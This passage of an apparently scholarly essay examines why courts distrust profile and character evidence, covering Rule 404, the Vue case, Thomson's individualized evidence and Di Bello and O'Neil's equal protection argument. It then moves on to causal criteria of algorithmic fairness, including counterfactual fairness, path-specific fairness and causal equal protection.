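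On its face, the estimate was strong evidence. Di Bello and O'Neil put the Hmong share of the local population at 6 percent, a figure that does not appear in the court's opinion. If 95 percent of smugglers and about 6 percent of everyone else are Hmong, the likelihood ratio is about 16. A juror who began with a 50 percent probability of guilt would raise it to about 94 percent. Di Bello and O'Neil also calculate that a Hmong resident would be 297 times as likely to be a smuggler as a non-Hmong resident. That number compares the smuggling rates of the two groups, so a juror who multiplied the odds of guilt by it would greatly overstate them.

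The 95 percent was one official's estimate for the cases his office had investigated. The estimate would have been too high if inspectors paid more attention to parcels bound for Hmong neighborhoods. But the judges' complaint was about equality, not arithmetic, so an exact figure would not have resolved it.

### The rule against character evidence

U.S. federal courts generally do not allow arguments from what a person is like to what that person did. The U.S. Code's *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015) bars using evidence of someone's character to prove that they acted in line with it on a particular occasion. The ban extends to past crimes and other acts, so a prosecutor may not argue that a defendant probably committed this burglary because they have committed burglary before.

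Indiana University's text of Rule 404 lists other purposes for which a court may admit a past act, including motive, opportunity, intent, plan, knowledge and identity. If the defendant stole a set of keys last year and the burglar used those keys, the theft shows opportunity. The same text also sets out exceptions for evidence of character itself. Defendants may offer evidence of their own good character, but the prosecutor may then rebut it. In a homicide case, the prosecutor may show that the victim was peaceful if the defense claims that the victim attacked first.

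Rothstein and Coleman (2024) call the part of the rule that covers past acts one of the most confused and controversial in the law of evidence. They discuss the federal hate crimes case over the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, in which prosecutors introduced the defendants' past racist acts. The rule appears to exclude such acts, although prosecutors may badly need them in a hate crimes case. Rothstein and Coleman suggest there may be a way to admit them.

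Most of the inferences that the rule forbids run from cause to effect, from character to conduct. But the rule does not ban all predictive evidence, since it permits evidence offered to show motive, which is also predictive.

The rule also does not cover every profile that people find troubling. Hmong ancestry is neither a character trait nor an act, so the judges in the Vue case cited the rules on relevance and unfair prejudice instead. Di Bello and O'Neil mention a gene variant whose carriers are twice as likely to engage in violent, aggressive or antisocial behavior. Carriers are not a recognized social group, but many people would object to the variant's use at trial for much the same reason.

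Di Bello and O'Neil name Federico Picinali and Mike Redmayne among the scholars who regard the resistance to profiles as an unwarranted bias. Redmayne suggested that a profile can be better evidence of guilt than eyewitness testimony. He also doubted that anyone could find a reason to exclude evidence of a criminal record that would not also exclude evidence of a motive.

Courts may distrust profiles because jurors could give them too much weight, or convict a man because they dislike what he is. That risk may justify caution, but Di Bello and O'Neil think the defendant would have a complaint even if the jurors weighed the profile perfectly. The complaint cannot be that the evidence is statistical, because courts accept figures on how rare a DNA profile is.

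### The missing causal link

One explanation is that a profile lacks the right causal connection to the crime. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a woman who breaks both legs when she swerves to avoid a cab. She could not see its color, but Red Cab operated 60 percent of the cabs in town that night. The cab was therefore more likely than not one of Red Cab's, and a civil suit requires no more proof than that. Most people would still hesitate to make the company pay.

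The hesitation remains when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third. One fires 95 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The first man certainly attempted murder, but it seems wrong to convict him of murder because there is a 95 percent chance that the fatal pellet was his.

Thomson suggests that people want individualized evidence, meaning evidence causally connected to the defendant's having done the deed. Testimony from a witness that the cab looked red would qualify, because the cab's being red would explain what the witness saw. So would proof that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, and that it turned into a drunken brawl, because the party would explain why one of them caused an accident. The evidence and the accident can also share a cause. If a red cab with a drunk driver hit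 a parked car four blocks away soon afterward, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. Thomson does not require causation to run in a particular direction, since the witness's memory is diagnostic evidence and the party is predictive.

Judith Jarvis Thomson accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic. But jurors who give a verdict cause other people to impose a penalty, and she thinks it unjust to do this if the verdict would be true only by luck. Individualized evidence provides what she calls a guarantee, a fact causally connected to the truth of the verdict. Jurors in a criminal case would have to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that they had such a guarantee, while jurors in a civil case would only have to think it more probable than not.

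Lee-Stronach uses Thomson's causal analysis to defend the idea that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability. Critics say this would allow verdicts based on statistics alone. Lee-Stronach replies that finding the relevant probability takes more than statistics, so a company that runs 60 percent of the cabs is not automatically 60 percent likely to be liable.

Thomson's account is difficult to turn into a reason for keeping profiles out of court. She asks whether evidence is enough for a verdict, whereas Rule 404 excludes character evidence even when the prosecution has plenty of other evidence. Her category also seems broad enough to include some profile evidence. If a violent childhood contributes to violence, it can be a cause of an assault, just as the party was a cause of the crash. An old burglary conviction may resemble the drunk driver's second accident, since one lasting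 disposition could explain both the old burglary and the one now charged. Thomson could answer that jurors have no good reason to think that the childhood or the disposition produced this particular crime. But then the profile is weak because the causal link is uncertain, and uncertainty is normally a reason to give evidence less weight, not to exclude it.

### Deterrence and autonomy

David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre start from the fact that a profile counts against people whether or not they offend. Punishment deters crime because it depends on what people do. As Di Bello and O'Neil explain the argument, someone who fits a profile has less reason to obey the law if the profile could help convict them even if they do.

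Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, makes a similar point about error rates. A grainy video shows 24 of 25 prisoners attacking a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner stayed out of it. Anyone who believes each prisoner is guilty because 96 percent of them are will be right about 24 of them. But the false positive rate will be 100 percent, because the only innocent prisoner will also be judged guilty.

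Roush adapts a factory example to show how overall accuracy can hide this problem. One widget in 1,000 is defective. In a batch of a million, an inspector who approves everything makes 1,000 mistakes by letting every defective widget reach customers. A colleague with a detector that errs three times in 1,000 makes about 3,000 mistakes but lets only about three defective widgets through. Which inspector is better depends on how bad it is to approve a defective widget compared with rejecting a good one, and criminal law treats convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty.

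In the prison yard example, the statistics are the only evidence, whereas a prosecutor normally uses a profile to support a case built on other evidence. Di Bello and O'Neil object to the deterrence account on this ground, and the account's defenders concede that statistics weaken deterrence only when they are enough, or nearly enough, to convict someone on their own.

Suppose a man has a 50 percent chance of conviction if he commits a crime and a 2 percent chance if he does not. Committing the crime then raises his chance of conviction by 48 percentage points. If his profile raised the two chances to 95 and 90 percent, committing the crime would add only 5 points, so deterrence would be weaker. But if the profile only tipped close cases, the chances might rise to 60 and 4 percent. Committing the crime would then add 56 points, and deterrence would be stronger than without the profile.

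Enoch and Fisher themselves point out that criminal records raise a further difficulty. People can avoid a burglary record by never committing a first burglary, so using records at trial need not weaken deterrence over a lifetime. Di Bello and O'Neil also object that the account gives the defendant no grounds for complaint. If the state owes effective deterrence to anyone, it owes it to the public, but the Vue brothers seemed to have a grievance of their own.

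David Wasserman and Amit Pundik object that when a court infers what people did from the groups they belong to, it fails to respect their autonomy or individuality as agents who make their own choices. Picinali and Redmayne reply that a juror can infer from a profile that a man probably committed a burglary and still believe that he freely chose to commit it. A juror who infers guilt from motive, reasoning that people often kill those they have quarreled with, also uses a generalization to infer a free choice.

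Di Bello and O'Neil consider another version of the argument, that it is wrong to treat the defendant merely as a member of a group. They think treating people as individuals means being open to evidence that they are exceptions. An employer fails to do this by rejecting an applicant because of an old conviction and ignoring a long record of trustworthiness since. A court that hears everything the defendant has to say is treating the defendant as an individual in this sense.

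Some defendants may be unwilling to use that opportunity. A Hmong defendant might not want to argue that he is unlike other Hmong people, and Di Bello and O'Neil accept that this could be a reason to exclude ethnic profiles. It would not apply to a profile based on unemployment or drug addiction. They also discuss the view of the philosopher Sarah Moss, who argues that a conviction requires knowledge, and that jurors who take seriously the possibility that a defendant is an exception cannot know that the defendant is guilty. Like Thomson's argument, this is about whether the evidence is sufficient to convict.

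### Unequal risk to the innocent

Di Bello and O'Neil's own explanation concerns the risk of a mistaken conviction. No trial system can eliminate that risk, but they think innocent defendants have a right not to face a risk that the state could reasonably reduce. How far the state can reasonably reduce it depends partly on the harms of protecting defendants, including that some guilty people go free and offend again.

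Di Bello and O'Neil then imagine a state that wants to limit the crime that follows mistaken acquittals. Defendants without a college education reoffend more often on average, so mistakenly acquitting them leads to more crime. The state therefore gives them juries of six and gives college graduates juries of twelve. An innocent defendant without a degree would be more likely to be convicted than an innocent graduate on the same charge. This seems unfair even if neither risk is excessive, and even if the state cares equally about both defendants and is responding only to the difference in expected crime. Di Bello and O'Neil conclude that innocent defendants also have a comparative right, which they call equal protection, not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on equally serious charges.

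Lawmakers have to judge these risks without knowing which defendants will be innocent or what the facts of any future crime will be. They do know that only some defendants will fit profiles for violent crime. If the rules allow profile evidence, prosecutors will use it against those defendants, and rational jurors will convict them more often because the evidence is stronger. The risk of mistaken conviction will therefore rise only for innocent people who fit a profile.

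The increase can be large. In one of Di Bello and O'Neil's examples, other evidence has narrowed a case to two men, each 50 percent likely to be guilty. One of them is unemployed, addicted to drugs and from a broken home, and people who fit this profile are 200 times as likely to commit serious violence as the general population. By their calculation, the profile raises the probability that he is guilty to about 99.5 percent. If he is innocent, he is now much more likely to be wrongly convicted, even though the statistic is accurate. The jurors cannot fix this by weighing the profile more carefully, because the higher probability comes from weighing it correctly. Di Bello and O'Neil argue that traces and eyewitness descriptions do not violate the right, since anyone might match one. Di Bello later helped to develop a causal version of the principle.

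Profiles can also help a defendant. A college graduate might want to tell the jury that graduates commit fewer violent crimes. This could hurt other defendants, because jurors used to hearing such statements may assume the worst about a defendant who makes none. A judge could instruct jurors not to do this, as judges do when they tell jurors to infer nothing from a defendant's silence. Even then, an innocent graduate would face a lower risk of conviction than an innocent person without a degree, which equal protection also forbids.

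But banning these helpful profiles would achieve equality only by raising the graduate's risk, whereas banning incriminating profiles lowers the risk of those who fit them. Di Bello and O'Neil think the graduate's right to reasonable protection should arguably take priority, and that courts should admit the helpful profile despite the unfairness. Rule 404 is similarly asymmetric, since it lets defendants introduce evidence of their own good character.

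One objection is that some people choose to fit a profile. A convicted burglar could have avoided a burglary record, so perhaps has no right to complain when a prosecutor uses it. Di Bello and O'Neil answer that someone who has served a sentence has been fully punished for the crime and should face the next trial on equal terms. They admit that they have no general argument against taking choices into account, and that choosing to associate with members of a criminal organization may be different. The concession is significant because past crimes are the main target of the ban in Rule 404(b).

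Another objection is that if most victims of a profiled group's crimes belong to the same group, admitting the profile might make the group's innocent members safer overall, even though they face a higher risk of conviction. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that this could justify the policy to those members as citizens but not as defendants, because the higher risk no longer serves an innocent person's interests once that person is on trial.

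### Burglary in general and one burglary

In their 2026 paper, Di Bello and colleagues deny the main premise of the 2020 equal protection argument, that a profile is evidence of guilt. A criminal charge normally concerns one act at a particular time and place, so evidence of guilt must make it more probable that the defendant committed that act. They argue that a profile supports only the generic claim that the defendant has committed or will commit a crime of this type at some point. If they are right, rational jurors would ignore the profile, so admitting it would not increase anyone's risk.

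In their burglary example, where the 1 percent of people with a record commit 80 percent of the burglaries, the likelihood ratio for a particular burglary is

P(record | committed this burglary) / P(record | did not commit this burglary)

Di Bello and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the ratio, because the numerator, the probability that this burglar has a criminal record, is unknown. The denominator is the same probability for an innocent person. It is about 1 percent, as in the whole population, because nearly everyone is innocent of this burglary. If the numerator is 80 percent, as it is for burglaries in general, then the ratio is 80. But one could argue that a criminal record is a lasting feature of a person and that a single night's events have no bearing on who has one, which would make the numerator 1 percent and the ratio 1. Di Bello and colleagues reject both answers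 because burglaries differ in place, time and method, and different kinds of people commit them.

They illustrate this with four settings, each of which accounts for a quarter of all burglaries.

| Setting | Burglars with a record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
| Wealthy area, nighttime | 70% | 70 |
| Low-income area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Low-income area, nighttime | 95% | 95 |
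| All burglaries | 74% | 74 |

Jurors who know that the burglary took place in a wealthy area during the day should use a ratio of 40, not the general figure of 74. If they don't know the setting, Di Bello and colleagues consider the ratio effectively undefined. But all four ratios are high. With even prior odds, a ratio of 40 gives a 98 percent probability of guilt, and a ratio of 95 gives 99 percent. The general figure can therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two, but the example doesn't show that the record is useless as evidence.

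Averaging is also the normal way to handle an unknown setting. By the law of total probability, the chance that this burglar has a record is the average of the chances in the four settings, each weighted by how likely that setting is to be the right one. The weights can be controversial. If the burglar opened a sophisticated lock on a weekday morning, the case may be unusual and there may be no statistics on similar ones. Yet the ratio falls to 1 only if burglars of that kind have records no more often than the general public. Suppose the jurors think there is a 90 percent chance that this is so and a 10 percent chance that the usual 80 percent applies. The numerator is then 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 80 percent, or 8.9 percent, and the ratio is still about 9.

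Di Bello and colleagues defend their refusal to average with an analogy to a witness who identifies the defendant from an unknown distance and in unknown light. Because the conditions may have been bad enough to make the identification worthless, they think jurors should admit that they cannot tell whether it is evidence at all. But if witnesses are right more often than chance across the range of likely conditions, the identification is still some evidence. Not knowing the conditions is a good reason to investigate them, and perhaps to refuse to convict without that information, but not to set the ratio at 1. Later in the paper, Di Bello and colleagues describe the specific ratio as close to 1, which does not follow from its being unknown.

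They also consider a defendant who, on the case-specific evidence, is 50 percent likely to have committed this burglary. Infallible evidence then shows that he has committed or will commit a burglary at some point. This raises the probability that he is guilty, although they say it is unclear how it could. Anyone who committed this burglary has committed a burglary, but not every innocent suspect has or will. Suppose 10 percent of innocent suspects commit a burglary at some other time. Out of 100 suspects like this one, 50 committed this burglary and 5 others commit a different one. Learning that the defendant is one of these 55 raises the probability of guilt to 50/55, or 91 percent. An old conviction is weaker evidence because it proves a different burglary, which the person who committed this one need not have committed.

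A better reason to doubt the ratio of 80 is that its denominator may be wrong. One percent is the share of the general public with a record, but the police don't choose suspects at random from the public. If they begin with known burglars, half of the innocent people they question might have a record. The ratio would then be at most 2, even if every guilty suspect had a record. In that case the police have already used the record to find the suspect, and a jury that applied the ratio of 80 would be counting it twice.

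A profile, such as having a criminal record, is more common among the guilty than among the innocent, yet the defendant would fit it whether or not he committed the crime. Di Bello and colleagues also use their distinction to reconcile these statements, saying that the first is true of crimes in general and the second of the particular crime. But both can be true of a single burglary, because learning that a man did not commit it slightly lowers the chance that he has a record, while preventing him from committing it would not.

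### Why courts accept motives

The distinction between generic and specific evidence does match one feature of trials better than the direction of causation. Courts routinely admit evidence of motive, such as a recent fight between the defendant and a murder victim. Such a fight is predictive evidence, just as a violent childhood is, so Di Bello and colleagues conclude that whether evidence is specific to the crime charged matters more than whether it is predictive. In an earlier paper, they reject a rule that would allow only diagnostic evidence at trial. Predictive evidence often helps jurors understand what happened and why, especially alongside diagnostic evidence.

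Inferring guilt from a motive still depends on a generalization. Quarrels differ as much as burglaries do, and nobody has statistics on how often a quarrel exactly like the one in a given case ends in murder. If jurors may not average over burglaries, they should not average over quarrels either.

Motive evidence has an advantage partly because it fits so few people. Suppose only 10 percent of murderers had recently fought with their victims, and one in 10,000 other people in the city had recently fought with this victim. The likelihood ratio would be 1,000. Both sides can also investigate a fight. The defendant can deny that it happened or show that the two people had made up, but a defendant with a violent childhood can rarely do more than point out that most people with such childhoods do not commit murder.

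Di Bello and O'Neil attribute the difference between profile evidence and motive evidence to what lawmakers can know in advance. Lawmakers can tell who has a burglary record before any new burglary occurs, but not who will have fought with some future victim. Anyone could turn out to have a motive for murdering someone, so any innocent defendant could face motive evidence.

People who are open to the same kind of evidence can still face different risks of mistaken conviction. Those with rich relatives, for instance, more often stand to gain from a death in the family, and so more often appear to have a motive. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that if evidence often points to innocent people of a certain kind, it is weaker against people of that kind, and jurors who weigh it correctly will cancel out the extra risk.

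Even when a jury weighs motive evidence correctly, innocent defendants from rich families can face a higher risk of conviction than those from poor families, or a lower one. Suppose that prosecutors can show a financial motive for 80 percent of guilty defendants, 20 percent of innocent rich defendants and 10 percent of innocent poor ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4 for the rich and 8 for the poor. Suppose the jury convicts when the odds of guilt reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent. If the other evidence makes the odds 5 to 1, a motive raises them to 20 to 1 for a rich defendant and 40 to 1 for a poor one. The jury convicts both, so an innocent rich defendant is twice as likely to be convicted as an innocent poor one, because prosecutors can show a motive twice as often. If the other evidence makes the odds only 4 to 1, a motive raises them to 16 to 1 and 32 to 1, and the jury convicts only the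 poor defendant. Motive evidence still spreads the risk more widely than a profile does, because it can count against a defendant of any background.

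## Why the usual causal tests condemn an honest footprint

Di Bello and O'Neil objected that profiles expose some innocent defendants to a higher risk of conviction than others. Philosophers have built cases in which groups' false positive rates, a seemingly natural measure of that risk, differ although nobody suffers for belonging to a group. In other cases, somebody does suffer for that reason even though the rates are equal. These cases led many writers to ask instead whether group membership causes the decision.

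### Unequal rates without unequal treatment

The two rooms come from *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021). Their false positive rates were 1/10 and 4/10, despite equal base rates. But moving a person to the other room would change neither their chance of offending nor their score, and the rule would convict someone who scores 60 percent whichever room they are in.

Hedden suggests that an algorithm is unfair to people as members of a group only if their membership causes or explains how it treats them, and being in a particular room does neither. He considers eleven statistical criteria that writers have proposed as requirements of fairness, and thinks only calibration might really be one. Unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, but they are not unfair in themselves and do not prove that an algorithm is unfair.

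*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives a case closer to ordinary life. A professor grades two class sections by the same imperfect signs of quality, and one section writes better papers. Suppose 80 percent of strong-looking papers and 20 percent of weak-looking ones deserve an A, and the professor gives an A only to strong-looking papers. In a section with 30 strong-looking papers and 10 weak-looking ones, 26 papers deserve an A and 2 of those (8 percent) don't get one. In a section with 10 strong-looking papers and 30 weak-looking ones, 14 deserve an A and 6 of those (43 percent) don't get one. A student in the weaker section may have a complaint about the grading criteria, but not about being in that section, because the same paper would have received the same grade in the other one.

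Long adds that when scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equal false positive rates require different thresholds for different groups. Judges would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. If officials instead used the scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would mean that Black defendants needed a higher score than white defendants to get it.

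The example of the two counties, which Di Bello and colleagues adapt from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), illustrates a related point about religion. The court relied on age, and religion doesn't affect age, so the same defendant with a different religion would have been the same age and received the same verdict.

The earlier example of the biased jury shows that equal error rates are not enough for fairness either. Prosecutors hid the jury's bias by charging many Black people on weak evidence, so the false conviction rate was 20 percent for both races. If they raised the share of weak cases among innocent Black defendants from half to three quarters, the rate for those defendants would fall to 15 percent. The statistics would then seem to favor Black defendants, even though the jury would be just as biased and more innocent people would stand trial. *Measuring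 Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of two talks by the researcher Sharad Goel, warns more generally that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

### Replies in defense of error rates

Hedden's original example involves coin flips. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes one reply to him, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Unlike a coin's bias, a person's chance of offending may stem from a history of mistreatment. Di Bello and colleagues share Hedden's intuition about the rooms but note that race is unlike a room. Changing a person's race would probably change much else about their life, so the room example cannot show that racial gaps in error rates are harmless.

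Loi, Herlitz and Heidari give a positive argument for comparing error rates. They hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal statistical prospects, whatever their socially salient traits. At a criminal trial, guilt is the obvious feature of this kind, so innocent people of different races should have the same prospect of acquittal. This is close to what equal error rates require. Hedden's and Long's cases give reason to doubt that a group's error rate measures any one member's prospects, but they don't refute the ideal itself.

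Another defense changes which people the analyst compares. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that equal error rates and predictive parity can be modified through matching so that they no longer conflict. Matching is a method from causal inference that compares people from different groups who are alike in other respects. In the two counties, an analyst could compare innocent Christians and Muslims of the same age, and the gap would disappear.

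But matching on the wrong feature can hide discrimination. Di Bello and colleagues imagine an algorithm that predicts crime from income in a society where employers discriminate against a minority. Among people with the same income, minority members are no more likely to be misclassified than anyone else, but discrimination is why so many of them have low incomes. It seems right to hold age fixed when comparing religions, but wrong to hold income fixed when comparing the minority with the majority.

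The difference is that religion does not affect age, but minority status affects income in this society. Di Bello and colleagues therefore conclude that the comparison should let a feature vary if the protected characteristic influences it. An analyst who does this asks what would have happened to the same person as a member of another group.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned that question into a formal test. Let A be the protected characteristic, X the person's other observed features, U the background factors that nobody observes directly, and Ŷ the prediction or decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every possible result y and every alternative value a′,

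P(Ŷ(A ← a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The expression A ← a′ means that an intervention sets the characteristic to a′. Both sides of the formula start from the same facts about the person, so it compares that person's actual situation with an alternative for the same person.

Checking the formula takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues illustrate with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race tend to prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose X, a driver's preference for red cars, equals U + 2A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else. Consider a driver with A = 1 and X = 5.

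1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what is known. Here U = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Action: set the protected characteristic to its other value, A = 0.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on it. The liking for red becomes 3.

An insurer that sets its price by X would charge this driver at level 5 instead of level 3, so the price is not counterfactually fair. An insurer that uses X − 2A would charge at level 3 in both cases. The fair insurer has to know the driver's race to remove its influence, and leaving race out of the formula would preserve the unfairness.

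A decision based only on factors that A does not influence always passes, but such factors can be hard to find. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 law students, assuming that race and sex affected entrance test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades. No recorded feature was free of this influence, so they estimated hidden ones. A model using all the features, including race and sex, had a typical prediction error of 0.873. The error was 0.894 for a model without race and sex, 0.929 for one using an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and 0.918 for one using the part of each score that race and sex did not explain.

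These results depend on the causal model being right. Kusner and colleagues admit that even experimental data cannot generally determine the equations needed for counterfactuals. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), someone must also choose which counterfactual worlds to compare, which is especially hard if race is not a cause at all, as some critics hold.

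Kusner and colleagues consider a lender that knows exactly who will default. If the protected characteristic affects default, perhaps because employers discriminate, lending based on that knowledge is not counterfactually fair. They accept this result because they want decisions that do not carry old biases forward. But a court that convicted every guilty person and nobody else would fail the test for the same reason whenever race affected who committed crimes.

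*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, so it must give positive classifications to equal shares of each group. A court that convicted only the guilty could not do this if the groups' crime rates differed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that the two standards are equivalent, and the example of the two counties shows that they sometimes differ. The age rule there is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, yet it flags more members of the younger religious group. Equivalence is more plausible when group membership causes the difference between the groups, as in the income and footprint examples below.

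### Acceptable and objectionable routes

Counterfactual fairness forbids every route by which the protected characteristic A influences a decision. This may be too strict. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the influence of sex through choice of department as fair. They define a decision as fair if changing A along only the unfair paths would have left the decision unchanged.

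Chiappa and Gillam also propose correcting features that unfair influence has distorted, rather than discarding them. Suppose biased referees take two points off women's references, and one woman has a score of 6. The system corrects her score to 8 and uses that to recalculate anything that depends on the reference. The decision-maker can still use whatever else the reference shows about her.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, similarly define discrimination as an effect along "disallowed" causal pathways. A construction firm should not let an applicant's sex influence hiring directly, or indirectly through the number of children the applicant has. But it may use a strength test even though sex affects the results. An accounting firm could not justify one, so the path from sex through strength to hiring may be fair for one job and unfair for another.

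They also applied the method to COMPAS data, assuming for illustration that it was fair to use prior convictions. They found that changing a defendant's race from white to Black, without letting this affect prior convictions, multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Requiring this multiplier to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. If unfair policing had contributed to the prior convictions, the adjusted predictions would still reflect it.

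Allowing a path does not justify unlimited influence along it. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that A's effect on a prediction along an allowed path should equal its effect on the real outcome along that path. For example, if low income slightly raises the chance of default, a lender that may use income should not treat it as raising the chance greatly. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains that a path-specific test covering every path is the same as counterfactual fairness.

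### Two courts and one answer

The difficulty for footprints appears when we compare two causal graphs:

- Income court: race → income → conviction, with income → crime as well.
- Footprint court: race → crime → footprint → conviction.

Imagine both courts serve the same town, where discrimination in hiring makes low income more common in a minority group. Twenty percent of people with low incomes commit a certain crime, compared with 4 percent of everyone else. The income court convicts everyone with a low income. The footprint court convicts everyone whose shoes match a print at a crime scene. Shoes match for 90 percent of guilty people and, by coincidence, for 5 percent of innocent people. For now, assume that race has no effect on shoe size.

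| Per 1,000 people | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 500 | 250 |
| Guilty | 120 | 80 |
| Convicted by the income court | 500 | 250 |
| Convicted by the footprint court | 152 | 118 |

To apply the counterfactual test to the 500 minority members whom the income court convicts, we infer their background circumstances, set their race to that of the majority, and recalculate. We assume that discrimination explains the whole difference in income and never makes a minority member better off. Then 250 of the 500 would have had higher incomes and the court would not have convicted them, so the income court fails the test.

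For the footprint court, we first sort the 152 convicted minority members into 108 guilty people and 44 innocent people whose shoes match by coincidence. When we change their race, incomes rise and crime falls, so 40 of the 120 guilty minority members would not have committed the crime. The court had convicted 36 of these 40. Two of the 36 would still have been convicted because their shoes would have matched by coincidence, but the other 34 would have escaped conviction, leaving 118 convictions. The footprint court therefore fails the test as well.

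The two courts still treat innocent people very differently. If discrimination affects the incomes of offenders and non-offenders alike, 200 of the 250 people who would have avoided conviction in the income court are innocent. All 34 people who would have avoided conviction in the footprint court are guilty, and they would have avoided it by not committing the crime. The footprint court would have convicted the 44 innocent people with matching shoes whatever their race.

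Di Bello and colleagues call the test's failure to distinguish such cases an overgeneralization. It is reasonable to object when an innocent person would have gone free as a member of another race. But evidence also fails the test when a guilty person would have been innocent as a member of another race. The 34 people would not have been convicted if they had belonged to the majority, but this gives them no reason to complain about the footprint.

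Path-specific fairness does not automatically solve the problem, because both courts' decisions can reflect the same unjust link between race and income. In the footprint graph, race affects crime through income, a step the short version omits. If the unjust link makes every later effect unfair, the path through the footprint is unfair too. Correcting the evidence as Chiappa and Gillam propose could then require the court to disregard footprints that guilty people really left.

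Calling the link from race to income acceptable creates the opposite problem. Di Bello and colleagues imagine a group whose members earn less because their culture leads them to avoid the "rat race", not because anyone discriminates against them. The link is then unobjectionable, but using income to predict crime still exposes innocent members of the group to a higher risk. An analyst could get the desired answers by forbidding the route through income and allowing the route through crime, but would need a reason to treat the two routes differently that did not depend on whether the low incomes were unjust.

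### Excusing influence through the crime

The first repair that Di Bello and colleagues offer supplies such a reason. It allows a protected characteristic to influence the decision through the outcome itself, which is called an outcome-mediated path. Influence along any other path still counts against the decision. The footprint court passes because race affects its verdicts only by affecting who commits the crime. The income court fails because the path race → income → conviction bypasses the crime. Income also affects who commits the crime, but this doesn't make the path outcome-mediated, because the crime has no effect on that court's verdict.

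This principle also gives plausible answers in the earlier cases. The cases of the rooms and the counties pass, because neither room nor religion influences the decision. The biased jury fails, because race affects its verdict directly. A perfectly accurate court passes even if race affects crime. If a jury hears about both a footprint and a violent childhood, the principle excuses the use of the footprint but not of the childhood, even though both are evidence of guilt.

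One objection is that the path from race to crime may itself be unjust. In the imaginary town, discrimination in hiring causes 40 more people per 1,000 in the minority to commit the crime. Convicting them adds punishment to the disadvantage they already suffer. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls it "compounding injustice" when a later decision adds to an earlier wrong. Excusing every path through the crime seems to excuse compounding injustice too.

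Di Bello and colleagues answer by separating the fairness of a verdict from the fairness of the society in which it is reached. The court decides whether the defendant committed the crime. If discrimination is part of the reason a person committed it, that person may have a serious complaint against employers or lawmakers, but this does not show that the court judged the evidence unfairly. Acquitting the person would not undo the discrimination, and courts can continue to rely on accurate footprints even when society owes its members fairer opportunities.

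The designers of the income court could make the same reply and blame society. Di Bello and colleagues find that defense of income-based algorithms inadequate, since designers should not ignore the society in which people will use their work. The income court turns discrimination in hiring into a higher risk of conviction for innocent people, whereas the footprint court convicts more minority members only because more of them are guilty, and an innocent person's risk is the same in both groups. The reply therefore supports the footprint court's verdicts, but it does not settle how severely a judge should punish people whom society has treated unjustly.

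The reply also depends on the outcome being the crime itself. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, segregated housing affects where people of different races live, and police make more arrests where they patrol more heavily. If an analyst defined the outcome as arrest, the path race → neighborhood → arrest → decision would pass through the outcome, so the effects of the patrols would be acceptable under the principle. If the outcome were actual offending, that path would not pass through it and would remain open to objection.

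Another weakness of the principle is that it concerns only the causal path, not the effect on anyone's risk. Suppose a thermometer reads one degree too low for members of one group. A doctor could correct this by adding a degree to their readings, but group membership would then affect the diagnosis by a route that bypasses the disease. The correction would violate the principle even if it made the risk of error equal. Di Bello and colleagues allow for cases in which using a protected characteristic equalizes the risks, and their later principle, causal equal protection, is based on comparing the risks themselves.

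## A test that holds the facts of the case fixed

The thermometer example showed that a rule about causal paths can forbid a correction that makes the risk of error equal. Causal equal protection, the later principle of Di Bello and colleagues, applies to the risk itself. For innocent people, it requires that

R(1) = R(0)

where R(a) stands for the risk of conviction, P(C = 1 | do[A = a], do[Y = 0]).

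C is the verdict (1 for conviction, 0 for acquittal). A is the protected characteristic (for example, 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else). Y is guilt, so Y = 0 means innocence. R(1) is the chance of conviction if an intervention made everyone innocent and a member of the minority. R(0) is the chance of conviction if the intervention made everyone innocent and a member of the majority.

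Setting A allows everything that group membership influences, such as income or place of residence, to change with it. Setting Y to 0 removes any influence that runs through the crime, because everyone is then innocent whatever their group. Any remaining difference is extra risk of wrongful conviction caused by group membership. A matching equation for guilty people would set Y to 1 and compare the risks of wrongful acquittal.

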